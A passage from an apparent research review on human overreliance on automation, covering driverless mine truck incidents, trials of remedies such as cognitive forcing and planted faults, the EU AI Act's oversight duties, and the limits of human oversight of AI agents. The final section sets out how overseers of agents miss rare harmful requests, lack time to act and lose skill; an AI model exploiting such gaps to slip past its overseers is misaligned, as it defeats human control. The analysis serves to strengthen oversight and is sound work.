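Other interviews suggest that controllers may miss things because they are overloaded. One controller described looking after 25 trucks on average, at a site where 40 drivers had once made their own decisions. A researcher who visited several control rooms saw controllers go up to six hours without a break, and occasionally a whole shift. A missed warning can look like complacency even if the controller was dealing with two other problems. More frequent reminders to pay attention would not help much in that case.

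Automation has also created new work. Mine employees told Pascoe (2023) that their remaining tasks included building virtual maps of the mine, calling trucks in for loading and clearing objects that the trucks had detected. The last task matters for safety. The trucks could not distinguish a tumbleweed from a vehicle, so a person had to decide whether a truck could proceed.

*From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) describes how some trucks detected banks of earth that were missing from the virtual map. When someone wrongly overrode the detection, the truck reversed over the bank. Technicians may have seen nothing in the way on their screens, so dismissing the warning could have seemed reasonable, but it was still underreliance because the detection was correct.

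### One mine and two very different rates

At BHP's Jimblebar mine, the rate of haul-truck incidents fell by more than 90% between the 2014 and 2018 financial years. But over the whole period, driverless trucks had 866 incidents per million hours and trucks with drivers had 968, a difference of only about 11%. Both comparisons use the same 998 incidents, which Pascoe and colleagues took from the mine's safety database.

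The figures differ partly because they measure different things. The fall of more than 90% compares the whole site at the start and the end. The other comparison averages each type of truck over several years, including the period when the driverless system was new. Early on, a driverless truck entering a 20 km/h zone would brake abruptly from 60 km/h and could slide out of its lane. If the mine fixed problems like this, driverless trucks could have done well in the final year despite a poor average.

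That can't be the whole explanation, because the paper's figures are inconsistent. The site's yearly rates were 589, 858, 724, 540 and 51 incidents per million hours. The paper gives an overall rate of 921, but an overall rate cannot be higher than the highest yearly rate. The two sets of figures must use different hours or different incidents, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Until someone resolves it, neither percentage is a reliable estimate of how much automation changed the risk.

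The types of incident are more informative than the totals.

| | Driven trucks | Driverless trucks |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 566 | 432 |
| Injuries | 136 | 3 |
| Contact with another machine | 135 | 32 |
| Truck left its lane | not listed | 190 |
| Possible collision detected | not listed | 135 |

Injuries fell from 136 with driven trucks to 3 with driverless ones, even though the reported rates imply that both kinds ran for similar hours (about 585,000 and 499,000). Many of the injuries with driven trucks were to drivers' backs, necks and shoulders, from rough roads and heavy loading, and a truck without a driver cannot cause those. Three quarters of the driverless incidents were lane departures or possible collisions. Counting each of these as equal to an injury makes the driverless trucks look almost as dangerous as the driven ones.

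The categories may also make driven trucks look safer. The control system can detect every departure from a driverless truck's assigned lane, but a driver who briefly drifts over the line has little reason to report it. Even so, Pascoe and colleagues are right that automation brought new hazards. The most common hazard was driver awareness with driven trucks and road conditions with driverless ones. A driver can see a wet road and slow down, whereas a driverless truck depended on someone to impose a lower speed.

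Company figures also favour automation. According to data that Rio Tinto gave Haight and Burgess-Limerick, its automated sites had 0.27 collision near misses per million truck hours and its other sites had 2.76. The automated sites are mostly in Australia, so other differences between countries may account for some of the gap. BHP reported 75% fewer collision incidents with Jimblebar's driverless trucks than at its mines without them.

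Rates from different companies are not comparable. Jimblebar's 135 possible collisions equal about 270 per million driverless hours, a thousand times Rio Tinto's near-miss rate for automated sites. The two companies almost certainly counted different kinds of event. Within each company, the evidence still suggests that there are fewer injuries and collisions when trucks are driverless.

### Incidents missing from the records

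The regulator's database holds 53 truck incidents from the whole state over more than 11 years. Jimblebar alone recorded 432 incidents with driverless trucks over a few years, because its database includes events too minor to report. A search for mode confusion in the regulator's summaries will therefore miss most cases that ended harmlessly, which could show how often the confusion happens.

Classification can hide incidents too. When Pascoe and colleagues first searched Jimblebar's database for health and safety events, they could not find some truck incidents they already knew about. Staff had entered many driverless incidents as "financial", presumably because nobody was in the cab to get hurt. A truck that slides out of its lane on an empty road damages only property, but the same slide could kill someone in a passing pickup. A mine that reviews only the incidents in its safety category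 could miss a pattern of such incidents until one injures someone.

Recent incidents often have no public explanation yet. AMSJ's *Two driverless heavy vehicles crash within weeks* (2024) reports that one of Rio Tinto's driverless trains hit stationary wagons in Western Australia in May 2024. The company had only begun to investigate when the report was published, so the report cannot show whether a person misunderstood what the train was doing.

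Records also contain little information about how often people approach automated machines safely. To calculate the risk of boarding a stopped truck, a researcher would need to know how often workers had done so and how often they had checked the mode first. If workers boarded stopped trucks 10,000 times without checking and one truck moved, the database would record only that one boarding.

The database can even include incidents in which automation prevented harm. In January 2018, lightning struck a driverless truck and a tyre exploded, which the mine reported as a potentially serious occurrence. Haight and Burgess-Limerick point out that the result could have been worse with a driver in the cab. At another mine, a rockfall buried a drill that was working with nobody beside it.

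People's successes are just as hard to find in incident records. In May 2018, someone entered the wrong boundary for an automated drill rig, and the rig crossed a line of cones into an area where people were working. Workers saw it behind a crewed drill and called the control room, which stopped it about 15 metres away. The event is in the database because the rig crossed the cones. If someone had noticed the error before the rig moved, there would probably have been nothing to report.

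## Trials of ways to prevent overreliance and keep skills

Researchers have tested few overreliance remedies on workers in dangerous jobs. Airports have long inserted fake threats into baggage X-rays, and one trial tested visual explanations with experienced factory inspectors. Most other trials used students or online volunteers in tasks where mistakes could not hurt anyone. Their results may show which remedies are worth testing in a mine or a control room, but not how well those remedies would work there.

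### Leaving the decision with the worker

One remedy is to let the AI recommend and the worker decide. A worker who has to judge every case gets some practice and has a reason to stay involved.

In *Safeguarding worker psychosocial well-being in the age of AI*, Passalacqua, Pellerin and colleagues (2025) compared this arrangement with full automation on the snowshoe line from the training experiment. Each of 102 engineering students inspected 30 snowshoes with no AI, with an AI that recommended a decision, or with an AI that made the decision. This time the researchers studied how people worked while the AI was on. The training experiment had a very similar set-up and the same number of students, so the two papers may describe the same people and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

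In an experiment in Passalacqua's thesis, *Exploring Psychosocial, Cognitive, and Behavioural Factors in Supply Chain Operations* (2024), students who made the final decision found the work more meaningful than those who carried out the AI's decisions, and were more motivated by a sense that it was worthwhile. Passalacqua also concludes that they felt more autonomous, but that difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.27).

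In the first session, students with full automation finished much faster than the others. Those with partial automation were no faster than students with no AI, but they were more accurate (*p* = 0.044). Passalacqua reports that full automation no longer had a significant advantage over partial automation in a second session, but those results cover only about 30 students.

The experiment could not test overreliance on the fully automated system, because that system never made a mistake. The recommending AI was wrong about one snowshoe in 30, and students knew it. Passalacqua and colleagues advise factories to use systems that let workers confirm or override the AI, mainly to keep them motivated. But workers who can override an AI don't always do so when they should. In the circuit-board experiment, students could add any defect the robot had missed, but they overlooked a third of those defects.

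### Deciding before seeing the advice

A worker who sees the AI's answer first may just look for reasons to agree with it. Cognitive forcing means interrupting that habit, for example by making the worker commit to an answer before seeing the advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, which use checklists and deliberate pauses for the same purpose.

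In the best-known trial, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI advised them and named the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its advice and an explanation at once. Others had to decide first and could then revise their answer, others had to wait 30 seconds for the advice, and others had to click a button to see it. The table gives the results for picking the ingredient.

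| | Advice shown at once | Decide first, wait or click | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice | 64% | 48% | n/a |
| Correct when the advice was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Correct on all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance by a quarter, but on meals where the AI was wrong, participants still did far worse than people who had no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the trial is no better evidence for having people decide first than for making them wait 30 seconds.

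Accuracy on all meals was almost the same with and without forcing, so losses when the AI was right must have roughly cancelled the gains when it was wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues also note that forcing made people rely less on correct advice. The figures in the table imply that when the AI was right, participants were correct on about 72% of meals if they saw the advice at once, and on about 67% with forcing. Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 5 when it was right, so it would raise overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about one time in five.

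These figures are rough and based on the assumption that all mistakes are equally bad. If a mistake after wrong advice does 20 times as much harm as one after right advice, forcing is worthwhile once the AI is wrong in more than about 1 case in 77. So a plant would need to know both its AI's error rate and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex but were not significantly less willing to use them. People who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A firm that chooses the interface its workers like best could therefore be choosing the one with which they miss the most errors. But workers who dislike a forced step may rush it, for instance by entering any answer to unlock the advice.

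Forcing designs don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence with help from an AI. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the AI's influence on participants, particularly those who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

Having workers decide before they see the AI's advice would also suit some hazardous jobs better than others. An inspector looking at photographs of welds usually has time to decide first. In the simulated formaldehyde plant, the recommender mainly helped operators make their first move sooner, and an operator who had to diagnose the fault before seeing the advice could lose most of that benefit.

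### Showing reasons, evidence and modes

Explanations helped most in the Siemens factory experiment. Inspectors who saw a heatmap of suspicious areas made about 3 errors each, while those who saw only the AI's score made about 13. The AI alone made 5, so inspectors with the heatmap must have overruled some of its mistakes. But most of the improvement came from rejecting good advice less often.

This is strong evidence by the standards of the field, because the participants were experienced and the boards were real products. A heatmap is also easier to check than many explanations, because it shows inspectors where to look and they can confirm or refute it with one glance at the board.

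An explanation that is hard to check may only make the advice more persuasive. *AI Watchdog* cites evidence that explanations can increase acceptance of wrong recommendations. The language model's explanations in *To Believe or Not To Believe* also had this effect. In the meal experiment, adding the AI's confidence level to an explanation made no significant difference.

People may do better when they can see the evidence behind an AI's answer. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 online participants to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Participants could open the two documents behind the verdict, and rated them the most useful information whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less when the AI also gave a written explanation. Participants who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations,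 while those who trusted it less tended to use the documents.

Evidence also has to be easy to reach. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which participants opened links to an AI's sources only 22–28% of the time. This suggests that control rooms should show pressure and flow readings beside the AI's recommendation instead of on another screen, though none of these experiments involved running a plant.

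A worker can also learn from how colleagues used the AI. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) describes a year-long study of 42 hospital staff, including cancer specialists, who used an AI to plan radiation treatment. Planning became 15% faster, but after a few months one specialist said, "My intuition is rusting." The researchers then added a panel that showed who had made each earlier decision, when and why. Only clinicians could see it, to ease fears of surveillance. The researchers report that the panel helped staff question the AI, but their evidence comes from interviews, workshops and sessions in which staff thought aloud, which cannot show whether staff caught more bad plans or recovered any skill.

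The evidence for displaying a machine's current mode is weaker. The workers about to board the driverless trucks in 2019 did not look at the mode lights, and most of the pilots Sarter and colleagues studied looked at the mode display without noticing the problem. A boarding ladder that stayed locked until the truck was in its safe mode would not depend on anyone reading a light.

### Planting known faults

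People miss rare targets more often than common ones. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite a simulated baggage search in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Airports try to counter this with threat image projection, which adds pictures of guns, knives and bombs to X-rays of real bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was a planted one. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* suggests this might help because threats become less rare and regular feedback keeps screeners motivated.

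In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images of prohibited items that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. About 3% of bags had one. The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items, and screeners found 79% of those hidden in baggage. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had almost 50% higher odds of passing these covert tests.

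Planted faults can therefore measure a real skill, but they overstate it. Screeners found a larger share of the planted threats than of the real ones, and their score on planted images rose over the four years. They may have improved or come to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues cite a study at another airport in which screeners judged about a third of such images unrealistic.

The airport data can't show whether planting threats improves detection, because every screener saw planted threats. Experiments have had mixed results. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a trial in which airport agents searched five sets of bags, with many threats in the fourth set and few in the others. Their detection improved in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. Chen and Howe note that such effects wear off over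 a few dozen images. A busy inspector could view that many in less than an hour, so planted faults would have to keep appearing.

In two laboratory experiments, Chen and Howe compared pairs of people searching the same pictures with individuals searching pictures to which many targets had been added, raising the share with a target from 4% to 44%. In the second, more realistic experiment, the planted targets increased both correct detections and false alarms. People became more willing to report a target, but there was no convincing evidence that they were better at telling targets from harmless shapes. In the first experiment, people searching with planted targets also took longer to clear a picture with no target, at 22.8 seconds compared with 13.5 seconds for people working in pairs. Extra false alarms may be acceptable if each one requires a second look at a weld and a miss could cause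 a crane to collapse.

Planted faults also have to resemble the real danger. In another experiment that Chen and Howe cite, putting a water bottle in 44% of bags did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%. By the same logic, planting pictures of missing hard hats would probably not help an inspector find cracked welds.

The method needs a further change to prevent overreliance on AI. The X-ray machines in the airport study had no automatic detection of explosives, so the study tested vigilance without an AI's help. In a factory where software marks defects, managers would have to plant defects that the software leaves unmarked, or the inspector would only practise agreeing with it. Buser and colleagues found that it took about 100 planted images per screener to compare screeners even roughly. An inspector who sees 200 pictures a shift, 3% of them planted, would take about 17 shifts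 to see that many.

A fault added as a test is safe in a photograph but could be dangerous on a live plant, where an operator might respond by closing a real valve. Control rooms would need to run the test on a simulator or reveal it before anyone acts.

### Making workers answerable for checking

People may check more carefully if they expect to explain their decisions. Le and Kunz (2026), in *When humans stop thinking*, tested this in six experiments with 1,370 participants, who imagined themselves in service jobs such as marketing or customer support. In the first, they reviewed four social media posts that an AI had written for a clothes shop. Two contained mistakes, one of them a claim that the shop never closed. The researchers told some participants to check thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager, and the rest to do a basic check with no review afterwards.

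People who felt less accountable for checking scored higher on a measure of complacency, and more complacent people were more likely to accept the wrong posts. The effect was small. The two groups differed by only 0.44 points on a seven-point scale of how accountable they felt. By the paper's estimates, feeling that much less accountable would raise the odds of accepting the false opening hours by about 7% through complacency. Accountability had no significant direct effect.

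The analysis also seems to rely on how accountable participants said they felt, not on which instructions they received. Conscientious people may feel accountable and check carefully whatever their instructions, so differences between people may explain some of the link between the two. A second experiment with 160 retail employees gave similar results but has the same weakness.

In a later experiment, the link between low accountability and complacency was clear only when the task was complex and participants were busy. In another, Le and Kunz compared judging people by their results with judging them by whether they followed procedure. More complacent participants were more inclined to accept wrong output if they were judged by procedure, but not if they were judged by results. In an article for managers, Kunz and Le therefore recommend holding employees accountable for outcomes. But at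 an average level of complacency, people judged by results seem to have been no less inclined to accept wrong output than those judged by procedure, so judging people by results might not reduce errors overall.

Outcomes are a poor basis for judging workers in hazardous jobs, because skipping a check usually causes no harm. Punishing only the few whose skipped checks cause harm may teach others to hide mistakes. Planted faults are a fairer test, since every inspector can be judged regularly on whether they catch them, without anyone getting hurt. In the *Redundant Automation Monitoring* experiment, people who shared a monitoring job put in less effort unless they expected feedback on their individual performance.

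### Practice with failures and without the AI

Seeing an AI fail should teach trainees that it can be wrong and what its mistakes look like. The snowshoe trainees whose AI sometimes failed later did better without it, but they had also made the decisions themselves, which may explain the improvement. The effect of a single lesson is unlikely to last. The airport agents in the five-set trial had only recently finished training but still missed more threats when threats were rare. In the simulated bricklaying task, people who had seen the robot make errors tended to trust it again under time pressure.

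Regular work without the AI should preserve skills better, but it can let more faults through. In the circuit-board experiment, people working alone missed 15.4% of defects, while a person and the robot together missed 1.8%. If a factory switched its robot off for one shift in 20, the overall miss rate would rise to about 2.5%. To offset that, people on the other 19 shifts would have to miss only about 20% of the defects the robot left unmarked, instead of 34%. People who worked alone throughout missed 15% of those defects, so the practice would have to restore most of the attention people lose when they work with the robot.

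Alternating between working with and without AI may not protect skill. The Polish doctors did almost half of their later examinations without AI, but their unaided detection rate still fell. A change in patients may account for part of the drop. It is still unknown how much unaided practice is enough to keep skills.

A safer version has the worker inspect first while the AI runs unseen, then shows the worker what the AI found before the product leaves the line. The worker gets full practice and immediate feedback, and the AI still catches some of what the worker missed. This uses the decide-first design to maintain skill, and it takes as much inspection time as working without AI.

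Operators need a simulator to practise handling faults that occur once in several years. This puts no one in danger, and four simulator days a year would take up less than 2% of a full-time operator's shifts. Since skill at mental tasks tends to fade faster than physical skill, operators should probably spend those days diagnosing unfamiliar faults, sometimes with a recommender that gives wrong advice.

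### Barriers that work when nobody is watching

All these remedies are meant to make people more alert or more skilled. An engineered barrier limits the damage when that fails. After the Wilpinjong collision, for example, the mine fitted a system that stops a dozer when it comes too close to the excavator. Such a barrier responds to a physical quantity such as distance, speed or pressure, so its response does not depend on who made the mistake.

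In the US data, lorries that braked automatically had a lower crash rate than those that only warned the driver. The comparison is rough because the lorries may have differed in other ways, but the result is consistent with some drivers missing or ignoring warnings. An automatic stop that works 95 times out of 100 would prevent far more collisions than an interface change that cuts overreliance by a quarter.

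Barriers can fail when a sensor breaks or staff override a stop, and people may take more risks because they trust the machine to brake. Staff also have a reason to disable a barrier that stops work too often, as many lorry drivers do with lane keeping. Barriers do nothing to preserve skill. They also cover only dangers that a sensor can detect and a safe stop can resolve, so an exclusion zone does not help an inspector whose software has missed a cracked weld.

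Where a reliable barrier is possible, it should be the first remedy, and its sensors should be separate from the AI's. The other remedies matter most for judgments that no barrier can check.

| Remedy | Problem addressed | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker makes the final decision | Low motivation, lost practice | 102 students inspecting snowshoes | Slower than full automation; no fair test of overreliance |
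| Decide before seeing advice | Overreliance | 199 online participants choosing food | Less use of right advice; takes time |
| Show reasons that are easy to check | Overreliance and underreliance | 48 experienced factory inspectors | Other explanations can make wrong advice more persuasive |
| Show the current mode | Mode confusion | Mostly incidents and simulator studies | People overlook or misread the display |
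| Plant known faults | Missed rare faults | Four years of airport data, plus laboratory trials | More false alarms; rarely tested alongside AI |
| Make workers answer for checking | Complacency | Six experiments on imagined service jobs | Small effects; may discourage reporting |
| Show trainees failures | Overreliance | Snowshoe training experiment | Cause unclear; effect may fade |
| Schedule work without AI | Skill erosion | Indirect, from doctors who alternated | Lets more faults through; amount needed unknown |
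| Automatic stops and exclusion zones | Injury after any of these lapses | Crash records from 54,250 lorries | Only covers dangers a sensor can detect |

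## What the findings mean for human oversight of more capable AI

European law will soon require human oversight of many AI systems, but researchers have barely tested ways to keep the overseers alert and skilled. Developers and governments also count on people to catch the mistakes of AI far more capable than a routing program or a production-line camera. The evidence from mines and factories helps show when people can realistically do this.

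### What the rules ask of overseers

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires companies that provide high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they run. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able "to remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output, known as automation bias.

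Knowing that a system can make mistakes may not help overseers much on its own. The students in the circuit-board experiment knew that the robot could miss defects, because their task was to find the ones it had missed, and they still overlooked a third. Article 14 does not state what share of errors overseers should catch, or require anyone to measure what share they do catch.

The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border work. A second person may add less than this rule implies. In the *Redundant Automation Monitoring* experiment, two people who shared a monitoring job did no better than one person alone.

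None of these duties apply yet. In July 2026, EU lawmakers postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The main reasons given in the amending regulation, published on the EU's law database EUR-Lex, are late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. A company that sells a type and model of AI system before the deadline can keep selling it without meeting the duties, as long as the design does not change.

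The same amendment took machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk rules. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

The rest of the Machinery Regulation mostly applies from 20 January 2027, according to Baker McKenzie's *Machinery Regulation* (2024). It depends less on an alert supervisor than Article 14 does. Under the text on EUR-Lex (2026), an autonomous mobile machine must give its remote supervisor a complete and accurate view of its movements and working area, and warn of danger. The machine must not be able to run while this supervisory function is off. But its control system must also perform the safety functions by itself, and the machine must either work inside a protected zone or detect people and obstacles nearby. Emergency stops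 must back up other safeguards, not replace them.

Some of these requirements address failures seen in the mining incidents. For example, one is meant to prevent a machine from starting unexpectedly when communications return, which is roughly what happened at Goonyella. However, the supervision clause does not limit how many machines one person may watch. At Wilpinjong, the supervisor had the camera views but was busy with another dozer.

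Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum published *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* in 2015. It is a code of practice, so a mine can comply with the law in other ways, but a court may use the code to decide what the mine should have known. The code ranks measures that remove a hazard above those that depend on procedures, and advises mines to choose systems that shut down safely when a part fails. Workers must be competent, and should know how to recognise a machine that isn't operating as intended. The listed risks include restarting a vehicle remotely without knowing what is around it, and losing experienced staff. The code does not apply to remote operations centres, where one person may supervise many machines at once.

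### Green's objection and the replies

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, argues that oversight rules can do harm if people are unable to carry them out. Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people cannot perform the functions these policies assign to them. Green argues that the policies therefore create a false sense of security, allow agencies to justify flawed systems by pointing to the people who check them, and allow both agencies and software vendors to avoid responsibility for the harm their algorithms cause.

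*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Green and Chen. Participants read the files of people awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score, and made a decision about each. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them. Working conditions can make matters worse, because overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule, as Green points out in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

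Green would make institutions responsible instead. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and supply evidence that the proposed human oversight works. It could adopt the algorithm only after a democratic review had approved both.

Other researchers accept much of this criticism but think organisations can design oversight that works. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, acknowledge that people may sometimes be unable to oversee a system, and that poor arrangements can give them responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They propose judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that individual overseers are effective only if they are morally responsible for the outcome and have fitting intentions. Roughly, they must know and control enough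 to deserve blame for the outcome, and they must be trying to reduce the risk.

The industrial findings suggest that Green's claim about people's abilities is too broad. The inattentive students still caught two thirds of the defects the robot missed, and Siemens inspectors with a heatmap made fewer errors than the AI alone. But Green's argument is stronger for judgments that are hard to check, such as bail decisions, than for those with a definite answer, such as whether a capacitor is cracked.

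The demand for evidence and the concern about blame also apply to industry. A factory that has never planted a fault doesn't know what share of faults its inspectors catch, so it can't know how much protection they provide. Haight and Burgess-Limerick traced the 2014 collision with a water cart to the driver's loss of awareness, although the mine had told nobody about the new intersection.

### Noticing a rare fault

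Oversight works only if the overseer notices a fault, understands it, has the time and authority to act, and can take over when necessary. Each of these becomes harder in a different way as AI improves.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes people in the loop, who approve each decision, from people on the loop, who monitor and step in when needed, and people over the loop, who set goals and review overall results. It also observes that these arrangements suit a classifier, which sorts a case and gives a person the result. The Siemens software is a classifier. An AI agent, by contrast, carries out a task in many steps, such as searching files, writing code and running it. A person may see nothing until the agent finishes, or may face many requests to approve individual steps.

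Suppose one person approves requests from ten agents that each make 30 an hour, which leaves 12 seconds per request. If 1 request in 2,000 is harmful, the overseer will see one about every seven hours, or roughly once a shift. If the agents improve until only 1 in 20,000 is harmful, more than eight shifts will pass between harmful requests on average. Both rates are far below those in most of the experiments. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on watching for rare signals suggests that few people would keep reading the requests closely.

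The improvement may still be worthwhile. Even if the overseer approved every request without reading it, fewer harmful requests would get through from the better agents than got through from the older ones when the overseer caught 80% of them. But the overseer might no longer notice if the agents got worse again after a software update or a change in the work. Only one in eight of the physicians whose AI gradually became less reliable said they had noticed.

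### Understanding what has gone wrong

An overseer who spots something odd must also work out what it means. In the simulated formaldehyde plant, people with the AI recommender reacted faster but knew less about the state of the process. People supervising AI agents could likewise understand less, because they see the result without having done the work that would explain it.

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, studied this with 40 experienced freelance developers, who built small web applications using any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. The researchers recorded their keystrokes and screens, then used software to estimate the steps an average developer would have needed without AI. The offloading score is the share of those steps that the AI saved:

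offloading score = (steps without AI − steps actually taken) / steps without AI

If a job would take 20 steps without AI and the developer takes 12, the score is 0.4. Developers with one hour averaged 0.45, compared with 0.31 for those with four hours (*p* = 0.018). The one-hour group also seemed to keep more AI-written code (15% compared with 5%), though that difference could be due to chance.

Afterwards, developers answered questions about how their own programs worked. In general, those who had offloaded more work to the AI understood less. One group offloaded a lot and still understood their programs well, apparently because they used the AI to learn about unfamiliar parts of the task. The general pattern is hard to interpret because a developer with one hour has less time both to do the work and to understand it. Still, a firm that gives overseers little time should expect them to understand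 less of what they approve.

Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish losing a narrow skill from losing broader abilities such as critical reasoning. People need these abilities to judge whether an answer is sound, so losing them would weaken oversight of many tasks. The colonoscopy and snowshoe studies measured narrow skills, so they cannot show whether this broader loss occurs.

### Having the time and authority to act

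A stop button is useful only if someone can press it in time. At Wilpinjong, the new system leaves less than four seconds between the alert and the automatic stop. An AI agent can send a message or delete a file faster than that, so an overseer watching it work will often see an action only after it has happened.

Supervising more machines reduces the available time further. If each agent needs two minutes of attention an hour, at unpredictable times, and the overseer deals with one agent at a time, then an overseer of four agents will be busy with the other three about 10% of the time when one has an emergency, since those three take up six minutes of each hour. With 25 agents, the average number of trucks one mine controller looked after, the figure is 80%. This assumes the agents have separate problems. If they all depend on one network or one AI model, they may all need help at once.

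Article 14 gives overseers the power to override the system, but they can find it hard to use in practice. A supervisor who halts production for a false alarm may have to justify the lost hour, whereas letting a doubtful output through will usually prove to be the right call. Gaube and colleagues list available time and clear responsibilities among the conditions for good oversight, and both depend more on managers than on the overseer.

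Output in software development can rise sharply without an obvious drop in quality. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that developers later reverted did not rise. If oversight had collapsed under the extra volume, more bad changes should have reached the product and needed removing.

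The result is reassuring but incomplete. If the share of changes that are reverted stays the same while output doubles, the number of reverted changes doubles. Someone also has to notice a fault before the team can revert the change, so a team that checks less carefully could leave more faults in place without raising the recorded rate. Planting known faults in some changes, and removing them before release, would show whether reviewers were still catching them.

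### Keeping the skill to take over

Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding aims for oversight. In a handover, a person takes control when the AI fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. Synergy means the person and the AI do better together than either could alone.

Handover may be the least demanding of the three, but it becomes impossible once the AI does work that no available person can do. Bainbridge's operators had at least run the plant by hand before. Someone supervising an agent that writes software in an unfamiliar language, or that controls a process too complex to run manually, has no earlier skill to preserve, so extra practice would not solve the problem. The system needs a safe state it can reach without the overseer's help, as when a chemical plant shuts down automatically.

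Workers who can no longer take over a task from AI may still be able to detect its errors. A site manager who can't weld may still recognise a bad weld or know which test would reveal one. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that organisations typically assign oversight either to subject experts, because monitoring requires expert judgment, or to people trained specifically to detect AI failures. But most subject experts acquired their judgment by doing the work. If AI takes over that work, as the surgical robot took over the trainee's part in operations, companies will eventually run short of suitable overseers.

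In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the programmers who learned with AI fell furthest behind on questions about finding errors, which is an early warning for human oversight of more capable AI.

### When an AI drafts the safety analysis

Engineers have begun to use AI to help identify hazards in new machines, so the person who reviews the AI's output may be deciding which safeguards a machine needs. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) models how an engineer could fail to consider some hazards because the AI's draft has directed their attention elsewhere. The title refers to these missed hazards.

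In the main example, an engineer working alone finds 85% of the hazards and the AI finds 65%. If the AI drafts the analysis first, Siddique assumes that four effects reduce the engineer's chance of finding the hazards it missed:

- The draft narrows the kinds of hazard the engineer considers, leaving 80% of them in view.
- The engineer spends most of the time checking the draft, and only 30% looking for anything new.
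- The engineer keeps only 70% of the findings that the AI did not make.
- Managers see how quickly the AI works and cut the time for the analysis to 60%.

Multiplying these gives 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.10. The engineer therefore finds only about 9% of the hazards the AI missed, instead of 85%. Together, the AI and the engineer find 65% plus 9% of the remaining 35%, or 68% of all hazards.

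| Arrangement | Hazards found in Siddique's example |
|---|---|
| One engineer alone | 85% |
| AI drafts, engineer reviews | 68% |
| Engineer does the analysis, AI handles formatting and paperwork | 84% |
| Three engineers and the AI work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
| Engineer finishes first, then AI looks for gaps | 90% |

Siddique states that nobody has measured these effects in safety engineering, and the ranking depends on the assumptions. The calculation for the AI-first arrangement includes the 40% cut in time, but the calculation for the engineer-first arrangement does not. With the same cut, Siddique's formula gives about 67% for the engineer-first arrangement, slightly worse than letting the AI go first. The engineer-first arrangement therefore loses its advantage if managers respond to the AI by shortening the schedule this much.

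The assumed loss of attention is also much larger than in the circuit-board experiment. There, people who worked after the robot found unmarked defects at about 78% of the rate of people working alone, whereas Siddique assumes the engineer's rate falls to 10% of what it would be alone. With 78% in the formula, the AI-first arrangement finds 88% of hazards, more than the engineer finds alone. The loss may well be greater in hazard analysis, because the engineer has to think of hazards rather than search a board square by square. Siddique also calculates that the AI must find at least 74% of hazards for the AI-first arrangement to match the engineer alone, but the paper's own formula gives about 84%.

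The model is most useful as a plan for an experiment. Researchers could give engineers the same machine to analyse, vary who goes first and how much time they have, and compare the results with a list of known hazards.

### Judging work the overseer could not do

Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that help people judge AI work beyond their own ability. One approach divides a large task into parts small enough for a person to check. Others use a second AI to point out flaws in an AI's answer, or have two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. All of these methods work only if checking a specific point is easier than producing the whole answer.

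The experiments on explanations support that condition. Explanations that were easy to check reduced overreliance, while written explanations from a language model increased it. An AI critic should therefore help most when it points the overseer to something concrete, such as a pressure limit that differs from the one in the equipment manual. A critic that offers only another fluent argument gives the overseer a second text to judge.

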